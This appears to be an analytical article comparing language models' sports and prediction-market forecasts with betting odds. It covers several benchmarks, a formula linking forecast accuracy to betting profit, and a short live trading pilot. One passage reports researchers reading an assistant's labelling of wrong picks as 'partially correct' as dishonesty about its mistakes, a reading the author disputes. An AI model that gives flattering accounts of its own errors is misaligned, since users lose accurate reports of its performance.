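Wang, Bian and colleagues asked six models to choose an outcome for each of seven kinds of bet on every World Cup match. The models could search, and the prompt included a bookmaker's handicap line, which shows which team is the favourite and by roughly how much. The models chose the favourite to win in 86% to 90% of matches. On average they got 63.9% of results right, compared with 64.4% for always backing the favourite.

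The models averaged 54.5% on handicap bets, where the handicap is meant to make both sides about equally likely. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 58.7%, but someone tossing a coin could easily score between 40% and 60% over 104 matches. The models predicted the exact score 13.5% of the time, the same as always predicting the tournament's most common score.

Each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, fewer than the 27 that occurred. This isn't necessarily a mistake, though Wang, Bian and colleagues see it as excessive caution. A draw is seldom the most likely of the three results, so a forecaster who has to name one result should rarely choose it. For example, a model may be right to give a draw a 28% chance and still pick the home side.

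*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with almost the same name, tested 13 systems. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 with search, predicted 70.7% of results correctly. A group of football fans got 69.7% right, while the bookmaker BetVictor's favourites won 68.3% of the time and Polymarket's won 65.4%. Claude's leads amount to a few matches, and the forecasts and prices came from different times and partly different sets of matches, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

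The study found no benefit from search in the three models it tested with and without it. This is consistent with LLM-SoccerArena, because the study gave the versions without search a prepared package of team news, statistics and any available odds. Search seems to help mainly when a model doesn't already have current information.

### What specialist models achieved

Statisticians were trying to beat the odds long before language models existed. Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published the best-known football model in 1997. It estimates an attacking strength and a defensive weakness for every team from past scores, giving recent matches more weight, and then calculates

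expected home goals = home attack × away defensive weakness × home advantage

with a similar formula for the away side. If goals arrive at random at these rates, the probability of every scoreline follows from the Poisson distribution. For example, if the home side expects 1.5 goals and the away side 1.0, the chance of 1–0 is about 12%. Adding up the scorelines gives a home win 49%, a draw 26% and an away win 25%. Dixon and Coles then adjusted the probabilities of the lowest scores, because the two teams' goals aren't quite independent.

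They tested the model on bookmakers' odds for the 1995–96 English season. Betting only when the model's probability was well above the bookmaker's made a profit. But the test covered only one season, and bookmakers now have such models themselves.

William Benter's work on horse racing in Hong Kong, published in 1994, is a more impressive result because he bet real money. Racetracks there use pari-mutuel betting, in which the track pools all the stakes, keeps a share and divides the rest among the winners, so the public's bets determine the odds. Benter built a statistical model of each horse's chances and then combined it with the public's probabilities:

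combined probability ∝ (model's probability)^a × (public's probability)^b

Past races determine the weights a and b, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the public gives three horses 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. With both weights at one half, the combined probabilities are about 45%, 30% and 25%.

If the track keeps 20%, the third horse has decimal odds of 4.00 and needs a 25% chance of winning for a bet to break even. A bet on it has an expected profit of 20% using the model's probability alone, but an expected loss of about 1% using the combined probability, which is just under 25%. Benter's method treats the public's disagreement with the model as evidence that the model has missed something. He reported significant profits over five years of betting this way.

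Ondřej Hubáček and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on player statistics to predict NBA games, rewarding it both for accuracy and for making different errors from the bookmaker's. It made a profit in simulated betting on the 2007–2014 seasons, but the simulation didn't test whether a bookmaker would have accepted the bets.

Simpler models can also come close to the odds. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026), a review of two sports statistics journals, describes an American football model that averages the points a team scores per game with the points its opponent concedes. This model was about as accurate as the Las Vegas bookmakers' lines. Matching the odds therefore doesn't require unusual skill, and a language model would have to improve on them to equal Benter.

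Schröder and colleagues considered adding five classical football models, including one of the Dixon–Coles type, to their World Cup comparison. They left the models out because they couldn't confirm when the forecasts had been made or reproduce them reliably.

### Horse racing with the odds hidden

*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 language models with statistical models and betting odds on 324 Japanese horse races from January and February 2024. Each language model could obtain data on past races in exchange for a deduction from its score, and used the data to write a program that gave every horse a probability of winning. The program made its forecasts at 9 p.m. the day before each race. The researchers hid the odds and experts' ratings, disguised the names and dates, and cut off internet access.

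They scored forecasts by log gain, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave the winner divided by the probability the winner would have if all horses were equally likely to win. A higher log gain is better. The last column of the table converts the average log gain into the typical probability given to the winner of a 14-horse race.

| Forecaster | Log gain | Typical probability given to the winner |
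|---|---|---|
| All horses equal | 0 | 7.1% |
| Simple statistical model, trained on 20,730 races | 0.462 | 11.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate language model | 0.525 | 12.1% |
| Statistical model with many more variables, same races | 0.608 | 13.1% |
| Expert's odds from the evening before | 0.679 | 14.1% |
| Last recorded odds before the race | 0.700 | 14.4% |
| Closing odds | 0.757 | 15.2% |

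None of the 145 runs, five for each model, was as accurate as the closing odds. Late information explains only part of the gap, because the expert's odds from the evening before were also far ahead of every language model. Nor can memory explain it. The races took place before many of the models were trained, but remembered results would have made the models look better. (A search of 431 runs, including control experiments, found no sign that a model recalled a result.)

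The models still did well with limited data. GPT-6.1 Sol's program was about as accurate as the more detailed statistical model when that model was trained on only 1,000 races. The statistical model was clearly better when trained on all 20,730 races, which were provided to it free.

Nine of the models also judged each race directly, without writing a program. Their average log gain was 0.316 with this method and 0.392 with programs. The difference was small for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 0.502 directly and 0.524 with a program over the same number of runs. A person who asks a chatbot about a race will usually get a direct judgement, which was the less accurate method for seven of the nine models.

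Xie and colleagues then gave five models the last recorded odds. All five improved, scoring between 0.701 and 0.713, while the odds scored 0.700. Most of that small lead came from correcting a general bias in the odds. A correction with one adjustable number, fitted to races from 2023, raised the odds' score by 0.010 without any information about the horses. No model was significantly better than the corrected odds.

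None of the models' programs used the horses' past form once the odds were available, so they never attempted Benter's combination. The charge for data is a likely reason. In another version with free data, the result was 0.011 better than the corrected odds, but this wasn't statistically significant either. It is still unknown whether a language model can add to racing odds.

Hiding the names and the news also removes some of a language model's usual advantages. A model can draw on training data about Brazil's football team, but not about a horse identified only by a code. The racing results show how well models forecast from statistics, and may understate how well they could forecast if given the horses' names and press reports.

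### Sports and bets without a good test

Nearly all the published evidence comparing language models with betting odds comes from football and horse racing. There appear to be no comparable tests for tennis, basketball, baseball or American football. Prophet Arena included a lot of sport but didn't compare models with bookmakers' closing odds.

League football has had less attention than the World Cup. *KellyBench* (2026) had models bet through a replay of the 2023–24 Premier League season at real odds, and every model lost money on average. It tests betting as well as forecasting, so poor choices of bets or stakes could have caused some of the losses.

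Even in football, the proper comparisons of model probabilities with odds cover only home win, draw and away win. Wang, Bian and colleagues scored picks for total goals, half-time results and exact scores, but did not compare them with the odds on those bets. Wang, Gui and colleagues collected forecasts of goalscorers, cards and corners, and had three models update their forecasts during matches, again without odds for comparison. Bookmakers may price some of these smaller markets less accurately than match results, so they might be easier for a model to beat, though the margins may also be higher.

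## Why a more accurate forecast can still lose money

A forecaster can lose money despite having a better Brier score than the market, or make a profit despite having a worse one. The Brier score measures how close the forecast probabilities are to the outcomes. Profit depends on whether the true chance is above or below the price, and the forecast affects it only through which side the bettor takes and how many contracts they buy.

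### The right side of the price

Suppose a Yes contract costs 50 cents, the true chance of the event is 60%, and a model's forecast is 90%. The model is off by 30 points and the price by only 10. Counting only the Yes side, the price has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and the model has a much worse score of 0.33.

Someone who follows the model buys Yes contracts at 50 cents each. They pay 60 cents on average, for a profit of 20% of the stake. A perfect forecast of 60% would have led to the same purchase. The model's error matters if it affects the size of the bet, because a bettor who believes the model's 90% forecast expects a profit of 80% and may stake far too much.

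When a yes/no contract is priced at 50% and a model forecasts 90%, the forecast is more accurate than the price if the true chance is above 70%, halfway between the two. Buying is profitable on average, before costs, if the true chance is above 50%. If it is between 50% and 70%, the model is less accurate than the market, but buying on its forecast still makes money on average before costs.

If a forecast for a single yes/no contract is closer to the truth than the price is, betting on it always means taking the right side. A more accurate forecaster can therefore lose only because of trading costs, a bad choice among several possible bets, or badly chosen stakes.

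### Accurate forecasts, losing bets

In this invented football match, contracts on the three results cost exactly $1 in total, so there is no margin.

| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 cents | 30 cents | 20 cents |
| True chance | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| Model's probability | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Expected value, on the model's numbers | +10% | −27% | +15% |
| True expected value | +16% | −20% | −10% |

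The model's expected Brier score, summed over the three results, is 0.0066 better than the market's. But a bettor who uses the model's probabilities to pick the bet with the highest expected value backs the away side and loses 10% on average. Overestimating a result's probability makes a bet on it look more attractive, so a bettor who picks the bets that look best tends to pick the model's worst overestimates.

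A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can also lose money by staking the same amount on every bet. Suppose six contracts each cost 50 cents. On one, the model forecasts 70%, which is the true chance. On the other five it forecasts 51%, but the true chance is 45%. The model's average Brier score is better than the market's by about 0.006, because it is much more accurate on the first contract and only slightly less accurate on the others. Someone who buys one of each can expect to gain 20 cents on the first contract and lose 5 cents on each of the rest, a net loss of 5 cents.

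GPT-5 lost money in Prophet Arena despite scoring better than Kalshi's prices. Part of the reason may be that the simulation by Yang and colleagues staked $1 on every market, whether the model disagreed with the price by one point or by thirty.

Bettors also have to cover the bookmaker's margin, which at 5% raises the break-even probability of a 50% outcome to 52.5%. At the World Cup, Gemini's probabilities typically differed from the closing odds by only about two percentage points. Even if those probabilities had been exactly right, Gemini would have found few favourites worth backing.

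Being right more often doesn't always make real traders more money either. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a 2026 paper by Joshua Della Vedova, who analysed 222 million trades. Small private traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

The share of winners a trader picks is a much cruder measure than the Brier score, since anyone can raise it by buying favourites. A trader who pays 85 cents a contract has to be right 85% of the time to break even, while one who pays 50 cents does well by being right 55% of the time. Casual traders were often right about things the price already reflected. The automated traders bought more than eight days before settlement on average, against about three days for casual traders, and this timing accounted for roughly 70% of the automated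 traders' advantage.

Profit also depends on how people place their orders. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that successful traders tended to post offers and wait for someone to accept them, while unsuccessful traders tended to accept existing offers and so paid the gap between the buying and selling prices. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits.

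Sports researchers noticed the problem well before language models. Zimmermann (2017), in *Wages of wins*, tested models on college basketball, the NBA and the NFL, and found that high accuracy in picking winners did not automatically bring high payouts. Payouts depended on which matches a model got right, since a correct pick of a heavy favourite pays very little. Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, showed that a bettor can also make a profit without a more accurate model, either systematically or by luck, so a profitable record does not prove good forecasting.

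A model trained only for accuracy can get worse at making money. In *The Losing Winner* (2025), Jang, Kim and Zhang trained a small language model to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, flat or falling. After training, the model classified more accurately but earned less in simulated trading. The training gave the same reward for a correct label whether the price moved a little or a lot.

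Choosing a model by calibration may work better than choosing one by accuracy. According to *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024), Walsh and Joshi found that a model optimised for calibration earned average returns about 70% higher than one optimised for accuracy. That is a relative figure, so a bettor can't work out from it how large the returns were.

### The profit formula

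In July 2026, researchers who had collected model forecasts with the company Sooth Labs published a formula that connects accuracy to profit:

expected profit = score gap + disagreement − cost of moving the price

The score gap is how much better the forecast scores than the price, and it is negative if the forecast scores worse. Disagreement measures how far the forecast is from the price. The formula works for any proper scoring rule, as long as the bettor sizes the bets to match the rule.

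For the Brier score, the derivation is short. Call the price q, the forecast p and the result y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then simple algebra gives

(q − y)² − (p − y)² = 2(p − q)(y − q) − (p − q)²

The left side is the score gap, counting only the yes side. A contract bought at price q earns y − q, so 2(p − q)(y − q) is the profit from buying 2(p − q) contracts. (A negative number means buying No.) Moving the last term to the other side gives

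profit = score gap + (p − q)²

before trading costs. This holds whichever way the event turns out, so it also holds on average.

In the earlier example, with a price of 0.5 and a forecast of 0.9, the bettor buys 0.8 contracts. Each contract earns 10 cents on average, so her average profit is 8 cents, or 0.08. Adding the score gap (0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08) to the disagreement (0.4² = 0.16) gives the same result. The researchers count both the yes and the no side, which doubles every term, so their sum is −0.16 + 0.32 = 0.16.

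A large disagreement term is not enough to make a bet profitable. If the price is exactly right, a forecast 20 points away from it has a score gap of −0.04 and a disagreement of 0.04. These cancel because nobody can expect to profit from a correctly priced contract. Disagreement is profitable only when the true probability is on the forecaster's side of the price. A forecaster who copies the price has zero for both terms and earns nothing.

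In a backtest, the Brier score of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster was 0.015 worse than the market's. The average squared difference between its forecasts and the market price was about 0.043, so the formula gives a profit of 0.028 per question, or about seven cents per contract before fees and spreads. If the backtest is sound, the system was less accurate than the market but could still have been worth betting on.

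*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) takes this idea further by training models to be less correlated with the market. It proves that lower correlation raises a trader's profit under most common conditions if the model's other properties are held fixed. An independent model that is slightly less accurate than the market can be more useful to a bettor than one that imitates the market closely. In tests on a highly efficient betting market, training for lower correlation consistently improved profits.

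The last term in the formula is the cost of moving the price. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, only 105 Yes contracts were on offer at 32 cents. Suppose the next ones cost 35 cents. Someone who wants 300 contracts then pays $101.85 instead of $96, which reduces the expected profit by $5.85.

This cost can determine whether a less accurate forecaster makes money. Polymarket once used an automated market maker, a program that sells contracts and uses a formula to raise the price as people buy. The researchers show that when a trader buys from such a program until the price equals her forecast, the cost exactly cancels the disagreement term, leaving only the score gap.

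Suppose the price in the example rises steadily from 50 to 90 cents as the bettor buys. She pays an average of 70 cents for contracts worth 60 and loses 0.08, which equals the score gap. She made money on the same forecast when she could buy every contract at 50 cents. Kalshi and Polymarket now match traders with each other, so the cost depends on how many contracts people are offering.

### What proper betting guarantees

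The researchers use the term "proper betting" for sizing bets to match the scoring rule. For the Brier score, the number of contracts to buy is proportional to the gap between the forecast and the market price, so a ten-point gap calls for twice as many contracts as a five-point one. For a given gap, the price affects what the contracts cost but not how many to buy.

In the example with six contracts, proper betting buys 0.4 of the first and 0.02 of each of the others. It makes an expected profit of 7.5 cents, where equal bets lost 5 cents. In the football example it buys the home side, bets against the draw and buys a little of the away side. The away bet still loses on average, but the other two more than make up for it. (A bookmaker's customer can usually bet against a draw only by backing both teams, and pays the margin on both bets.)

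Proper betting is guaranteed a positive expected profit whenever the forecast's expected score beats the price's and the cost of moving the price is no larger than the disagreement term, whatever the real probabilities are. The researchers also prove that for any rule that differs from proper betting in more than scale, there is some case in which a more accurate forecaster would lose money by following it.

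This adds little for a single yes/no contract, because any rule that bets on the forecast's side of the price is enough. The proportions matter when an event has three or more outcomes, or when a bettor divides money among many events.

The formula also holds for actual results. If a forecaster scored better on average than the price over a set of past questions, proper betting on those questions would have made money before costs. But a bettor needs to know in advance that the forecaster will beat the price, and cannot learn this from a staking rule.

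The guarantee also does not cover the size of the profit or the risk of ruin. It fixes the proportions between bets but not how much of one's money to stake, which Kelly staking addresses.

The forecast must also beat a price at which the bettor can trade, not just the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. Proper betting makes no bet when the forecast falls between those prices.

### The test on 94,453 forecasts

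The researchers tested proper betting on 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events in sport, politics, economics, cryptocurrency and other subjects. They count 18 models, but there are 14, three of which appear with two or three different prompts. Each of the 18 entries covered at least 600 events, often with several forecasts per event. The researchers had the buying and selling prices at the time of each forecast, and they simulated spending a fixed budget across all the markets.

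The table shows some of the entries. A positive score gap means the model was more accurate than the market. The return is the profit divided by the money spent. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Model | Score gap | Return with proper betting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | 0.0076 (0.0014 to 0.0136) | 38.9% (27.4% to 50.9%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0039 (0.0008 to 0.0073) | 29.0% (16.7% to 42.7%) |
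| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0033 (0.0003 to 0.0067) | 26.7% (14.4% to 41.4%) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −0.0059 (−0.0129 to 0.0009) | 16.8% (2.3% to 33.3%) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −0.0056 (−0.0101 to −0.0012) | 7.3% (−3.3% to 17.3%) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt D | −0.0065 (−0.0081 to −0.0050) | −0.2% (−4.6% to 4.4%) |

Five of the 18 entries, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a different prompt, beat the market by a margin whose interval excludes zero. Some of these intervals only just exclude zero, and with 18 entries, one of these results could easily be luck. But the five entries come from four fairly recent models, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were clearly behind the market, so I doubt chance explains the whole pattern.

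In simulation, GPT-5.5 with prompt B made a profit without better accuracy. As a share of the money spent, its score gap was −15.4% and its disagreement term was 32.2%, which add up to its return of 16.8%. With the other two prompts, the score gap was about the same, but the disagreement term was smaller and the return was lower.

Other ways of dividing the same budget did much worse. The table gives each rule's return, calculated from the published difference between that rule and proper betting.

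| Staking rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper betting | 38.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% | 16.8% |
| Equal bets on every market | 8.6% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| One equal bet per event, on the largest disagreement | 8.8% | −19.3% | −13.2% | −3.5% |
| In proportion to a Kelly-style ratio | 14.6% | 12.2% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Larger bets on smaller disagreements | −0.3% | −4.6% | −1.8% | −1.8% |

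For the three models that beat the market, proper betting was significantly better than every rule in this table. For GPT-5.5, most of the differences could be due to chance. Proper betting did little for the weaker models, and eight of them lost money or roughly broke even under every version of it.

The researchers also tested full Kelly staking, which carries winnings and losses over from one bet to the next. Seventeen of the 18 entries lost everything, while GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money more than thirteenfold. The formula they published can call for a bet larger than the bettor's entire funds, which the correct formula never does on a single yes/no contract, so this isn't a fair test of Kelly staking.

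*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) found the same general pattern in a smaller replay of past markets. Adding explicit rules for selecting bets, sizing them and limiting risk materially improved the results, even though the forecaster stayed the same. The sample was modest, and the conclusions are preliminary.

A forecaster's average score is a poor guide to the size of its losses. In a separate simulation, the researchers invented four forecasters whose scores were worse than the market's by exactly the same amount. With Brier-based proper betting, the forecasters lost between 30% and 77% of the money spent. The one that stayed closest to the market price lost the most. Small deviations from the price change the Brier score only slightly, so this forecaster had to be on the wrong side about 93% of the time to score as badly as the others.

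The returns of 27% to 39% are not a reliable estimate of what a bettor would earn, because the simulation assumes that bets don't move prices. Under proper betting, a bettor buys the most contracts where the model disagrees most with the market, but some of the largest disagreements are probably with old or careless quotes that cover only a few contracts.

In one of the study's examples, from a related set of forecasts, Kalshi traders in January 2026 could pay 5 cents for a No contract on more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month. Gemini 3 gave the rain only a 22% chance, after detecting that the market priced more than three inches as more likely than more than two. No more than two inches fell, and the simulated return was 1,900%. But nobody would leave many contracts on offer at that price for long, so a real bettor probably couldn't have earned that return on a large stake.

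Bets on forecasts far from the market price can dominate the results. When Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the price by 70 to 90 points, bets on their forecasts won only about one time in ten but still returned 198%. If a real trader could have filled only part of those orders, the return would have been much lower.

### Twenty-six days on Kalshi

The researchers tested whether proper betting could work in real trading by giving Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. The program checked the markets every two hours and searched the web for news. It ended with $360.67, a return of 80%, after paying $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

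In an earlier live trade, on 30 March, Gemini bet that the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, and the price of a Yes contract had fallen to 12 cents. Gemini determined that the official weekly figure would be measured too early to include the first deliveries. It bought 81 contracts and sold them the next day at 87 cents, for a profit of $60.75. Other bets on the same market reduced the net profit to $45.65.

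This was clever reasoning, and a model that reads official documents quickly might often reason this way, but a 26-day pilot can't show how often. The program traded in 129 markets, and if two or three of them had gone differently, the result would have looked ordinary. The researchers say the pilot can't establish a reliable trading advantage.

Such a small account also can't test the simulation's most important assumption, that orders fill at the quoted price. An order for 81 contracts may fill at that price when an order for 8,000 would not. Even at this size, only 236 of the program's 396 orders traded, because many markets had few contracts on offer.

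The pilot differed from the simulation in other ways. The program kept adjusting its positions and often sold before settlement, so some of its profit came from predicting the next price instead of the final result. The researchers excluded markets on what public figures would say, because models had done badly on them in earlier data. They also dropped a market on the month's "top AI model" because its rules didn't specify a ranking. Dropping it was reasonable, but even one exclusion can change the total in a run this small.

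One author works at Kalshi, which earns fees when people trade. Outsiders can check the public trading history, but a convincing result would need a much longer run, with more money and with rules fixed in advance. In *Prediction Arena*, which ran on the same exchange earlier that year, all six models lost money.

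## Whether models separate the chance of winning from the value of a bet

In the simulations of proper betting, a formula turned each model's forecast into bets. Someone who asks a chatbot what to bet on leaves that step to the model. The model may give a sensible probability and then recommend a bet that the probability doesn't support. The strongest models seem able to turn probabilities into sound choices when a question states the payoffs, but nobody appears to have tested this properly with betting odds.

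### Three errors

In the worked match, a model gave the home side a 54% chance of winning at odds of 1.80, and gave 23% each to the draw at 3.60 and the away win at 5.00. By those estimates, only the away side was worth backing. A model could still recommend the home side because it will probably win. This error is easy to miss because most of the tips succeed and the loss is small. A hundred $1 bets at 1.80 that win 54 times return $97.20.

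A model could also mistake long odds for good value. Here the away bet has both, but the draw also has long odds, and on the model's numbers it loses 17% of the stake on average. A tip on the away side therefore doesn't show that the model calculated the bet's value.

The payout could also change the model's estimate of the probability. Suppose a model gives the away side a 23% chance of winning when the user doesn't mention money, but 27% when the user adds that a $100 bet would return $500. The bet's expected profit rises from 15% to 35% of the stake, although nothing about the match has changed. Checking the model's arithmetic would not reveal this error.

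### A clean test

To detect these errors, a researcher has to change only the payout, in a way that carries no information about the event. For example, the prompt could explain that the bookmaker's regular odds on the home side are still 1.80, but that this customer has been given odds of 2.10 in a promotion, by random draw. Because the draw is unrelated to the match, the home side's probability should stay at 54%. The recommendation should switch from no bet to a bet once the odds pass 1/0.54, or about 1.85.

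Promotions on both the favourite and a less likely result would show which error a model makes. In the table, the model considers each bet separately.

| | Home win at 1.80 | Home win at 2.10 | Draw at 3.60 | Draw at 4.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, on the model's numbers | −3% | +13% | −17% | +10% |
| Correct advice | No bet | Bet | No bet | Bet |
| Model that backs the likeliest result | Bet | Bet | No bet | No bet |
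| Model that takes long odds for value | No bet | No bet | Bet | Bet |

The break-even point depends on the model's own probability, so a poor forecaster can pass the test. A careful adviser might also wait for odds of 1.95 before recommending the home side, to leave room for error, but caution can't explain recommending it at 1.80.

Testing whether the payout changes a model's probability estimate takes many runs, because the estimate varies from run to run anyway. If the standard deviation is four percentage points, detecting a two-point shift with 80% power takes about 63 runs at each payout. Each run needs a fresh conversation, or the model may repeat its earlier figure.

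Varying the real odds wouldn't test this separation, because real odds are evidence about the chance of winning. If the home side's odds drift from 1.80 to 2.10 and the margin stays the same, the implied probability falls from 54% to 46%, and traders may have moved the odds because they know about an injury. A forecaster that gives the market two thirds of the weight, roughly the best mixture for Bridgewater's system, should lower its own estimate from 54% to about 49%. The expected value at 2.10 is then +2%, compared with +13% if the estimate had stayed at 54%. A researcher who expected no change in the estimate would count this sensible revision as an error.

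Even a promotion could carry information if the bookmaker chose which bets to improve, which is why the test needs a random draw.

### The closest existing test

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a similar test, though not on sport. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they described a bet that lost 1 point if the event was false and gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if it was true, and asked whether the model would recommend accepting it. These bets have decimal odds of 3, 5, 10 and 20, so they break even when the event's probability is 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Smolin and Wilder chose the payoffs, so the size of a payoff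 was not evidence about whether the event was true.

Smolin and Wilder used the answers to estimate the probability at which each model switched from declining to accepting. Of the three models they show results for, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, switched closest to the break-even points. The weaker models were further off, and their switching points changed when the same decision was framed in terms of a minimum probability or how much worse one mistake was than the other. Models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that this isn't necessarily irrational, because it could be risk aversion.

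This is fairly good evidence that a strong model can avoid two of the errors. At 19-to-1, a bet that a patient has kidney disease has an expected value of +60% if the chance is 8%, but a model that backs the likeliest result would decline it because the patient is probably healthy. If the chance is 2%, the expected value is −60%, but a model drawn to long odds would accept. Either habit would have moved the switching points well away from break-even. However, every bet had odds of at least 3.00, so the experiment didn't test whether models refuse a favourite whose odds are too short.

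It also didn't test whether the payoff changes a model's probability estimate, because the prompt used to get that estimate didn't include a payoff. If a large payoff had raised the probability a model used when deciding whether to bet, the model would have accepted bets that its separately stated probability didn't justify. GPT-5.6 Terra's results make a large effect of this kind unlikely, unless caution about betting cancelled it out.

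The same experiment suggests that a stated probability is a good guide to a strong model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder tried to predict each answer from all of a model's other answers, then from its numerical probability alone. For the best models, the probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had run a similar test on medical cases, asking for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decision helped to predict the diagnosis even when the probability was already known, which means the probability left out some relevant information that the model had picked up. For the strongest models, the decision helped only a little.

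Economists can measure whether money changes people's beliefs, and the same method would work with a language model. In the experiment reported in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants estimated the chance of one possibility, called Urn X. Their payoffs were sometimes asymmetric, and the difference between their estimates with and without the asymmetry measures motivated reasoning. That difference was 6.5 percentage points larger among people who seemed to rely on the single best-fitting explanation than among those who weighed the evidence in the standard Bayesian way.

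*OptimismBench* (2026) tests whether models lean towards favourable or unfavourable outcomes by having them estimate both the chance that something succeeds and the chance that it fails. Fourteen of 16 models overstated the chance of the favourable outcome, while Anthropic's frontier models, an Opus and a Sonnet, understated it. If a model treats a winning bet as the favourable outcome, it could give a higher probability for "Will my bet on the away side win?" than for "Will the away side win?" The benchmark doesn't vary payoffs, so this is only a guess that would need testing.

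### Four assistants and a World Cup

The World Cup study WC2026-Agents, by Ding and colleagues, used real odds but had no control over the payouts. It tested the consumer versions of Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok's Expert Mode. About 24 hours before each of the 104 matches, each model searched the web, gave its probabilities and chose a bet of up to $100 in virtual money. The prompt described this as a research study and told the models not to refuse. They could still stake nothing, and they placed 335 of a possible 416 bets.

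All four models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Their forecasts were also very close to the odds, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. None beat the odds' overall Brier score of 0.469, but the gaps were tiny. Claude and Grok had slightly better log loss than the odds, and every model except Gemini had a slightly better Brier score than the odds in the knockout rounds.

In this table, a bet against the favourite means any bet on a result other than the one the odds made most likely.

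| | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return | Share of bets against the favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.4705 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| ChatGPT | 0.4729 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini | 0.4828 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |

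Claude and Grok had nearly the same Brier score, but Claude lost 18% and Grok gained 10%. They turned similar forecasts into very different bets. Claude skipped 31 matches, mostly backed draws and outsiders, and won a third of its bets. Grok bet on every match, nearly always on the favourite, and won two thirds of its bets.

Grok seems to bet on the most likely result regardless of the odds. With the average margin of 5%, a bet on a favourite with a 60% implied probability breaks even only if the favourite's true chance of winning is about 63%. A model whose probabilities stay close to the odds should rarely estimate a chance that far above the implied probability, let alone in every match. The chatbot that put $40 on Brazil against Norway gave Brazil a 55% chance. If the market's implied probability was also 55%, the odds would have been about 1.73, and the bet would have lost almost 5%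 on average.

Claude may have been looking for value when it chose its bets, or it may have been mistaking long odds for value. Multiplying its probability by the odds for each bet would show which. The published data include everything needed for this calculation, but the paper doesn't report the result.

A model that does the calculation correctly would also tend to back outsiders. With a 5% margin, an outsider with an implied probability of 19% breaks even at about 20%, so a forecast one percentage point higher than the implied probability is enough to justify a bet. For a favourite at 60%, the forecast must be three points higher. If a model's forecasts are also slightly too close to an even split, as Alur and colleagues found for other questions, many outsiders will appear to be good value when they aren't. That error comes from the model's probabilities rather than its decision to seek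 value.

The stakes show the same pattern as the choice of bets. Grok's stakes rose closely with its probability for the chosen result (a correlation of 0.85) but hardly with the gap between its probability and the market's (0.13). Ding and colleagues call this "Kelly-like", which overstates the resemblance. Kelly staking puts more on likelier results when the expected value is the same, but it puts nothing on a bet with a negative expected value. Gemini and ChatGPT also staked more when they were more confident (0.54 and 0.53), while Claude tended to stake more on its less likely picks (−0.20).

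*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with made-up currency, found that predictions with larger stakes were more accurate, and that Qwen 3 Max Thinking placed its large bets on the easy questions. Staking by confidence makes sense when every bet pays even money, because a 90% chance is then always a better bet than a 60% chance. At bookmakers' odds, the 90% chance may pay so little that it is the worse bet.

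After each match, the models received the score and reviewed their forecasts. Gemini labelled 86% of its wrong picks "incorrect", while ChatGPT labelled 36% of its own "incorrect" and 55% "partially correct". Ding and colleagues interpret this as a difference in honesty about mistakes. But "partially correct" isn't always an evasion, because a forecast that gave the losing side a 55% chance of winning may still have been a good forecast, and a losing bet may have been good value.

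### Whether betting against the favourite was a mistake

Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market was unprofitable for every model, and that models that did so more often had worse results. But in their own table, Grok gained 33% on its five such bets. Five bets are too few to prove much, but the other models' losses aren't much better evidence.

Claude made about 42 bets against the favourite. Suppose each bet had odds of 5.00 and a true 23% chance of winning, for an expected value of +15%, which would make Claude an excellent bettor. With equal stakes, it would still have lost money about a third of the time, and lost 24% or more about one time in eight. It would take roughly 1,500 bets to show with 80% power that such a bettor makes a profit. In *KellyBench*, GPT-5.4's best run recovered because of a single winning bet at odds of 10.0.

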